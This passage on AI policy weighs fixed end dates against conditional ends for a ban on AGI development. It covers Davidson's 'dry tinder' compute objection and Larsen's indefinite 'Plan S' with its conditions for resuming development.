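An end date limits how far hardware requirements can fall while the ban is in force, so it can keep the mandate within the lower levels of monitoring. It also gives people who want AGI a reason to wait. A legislature could require a new vote for any renewal, so that emergency powers do not continue by default.

A ban could end before anyone knows how to control superintelligence. It can also leave the world more dangerous when it ends. Larsen describes Tom Davidson's objection that Plan A would build up "dry tinder", meaning large amounts of compute that companies could quickly redirect to advancing AI if the rules collapsed. Limiting the number of chips would reduce this danger, but it would also slow progress in medicine and other fields that use AI.

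Governments could end the ban when a condition is met instead of on a fixed date. Larsen calls an indefinite halt Plan S and lists possible conditions for resuming development, including reliable lie detectors, ways to enhance human intelligence and progress in making AI safe. This protects against ending the ban too early, but nobody can say how long it would last. If meeting the condition took 50 years and methods kept improving, the ban would still be in force when a graphics card was enough to build AGI, and governments would again have to choose between more risk and universal monitoring.
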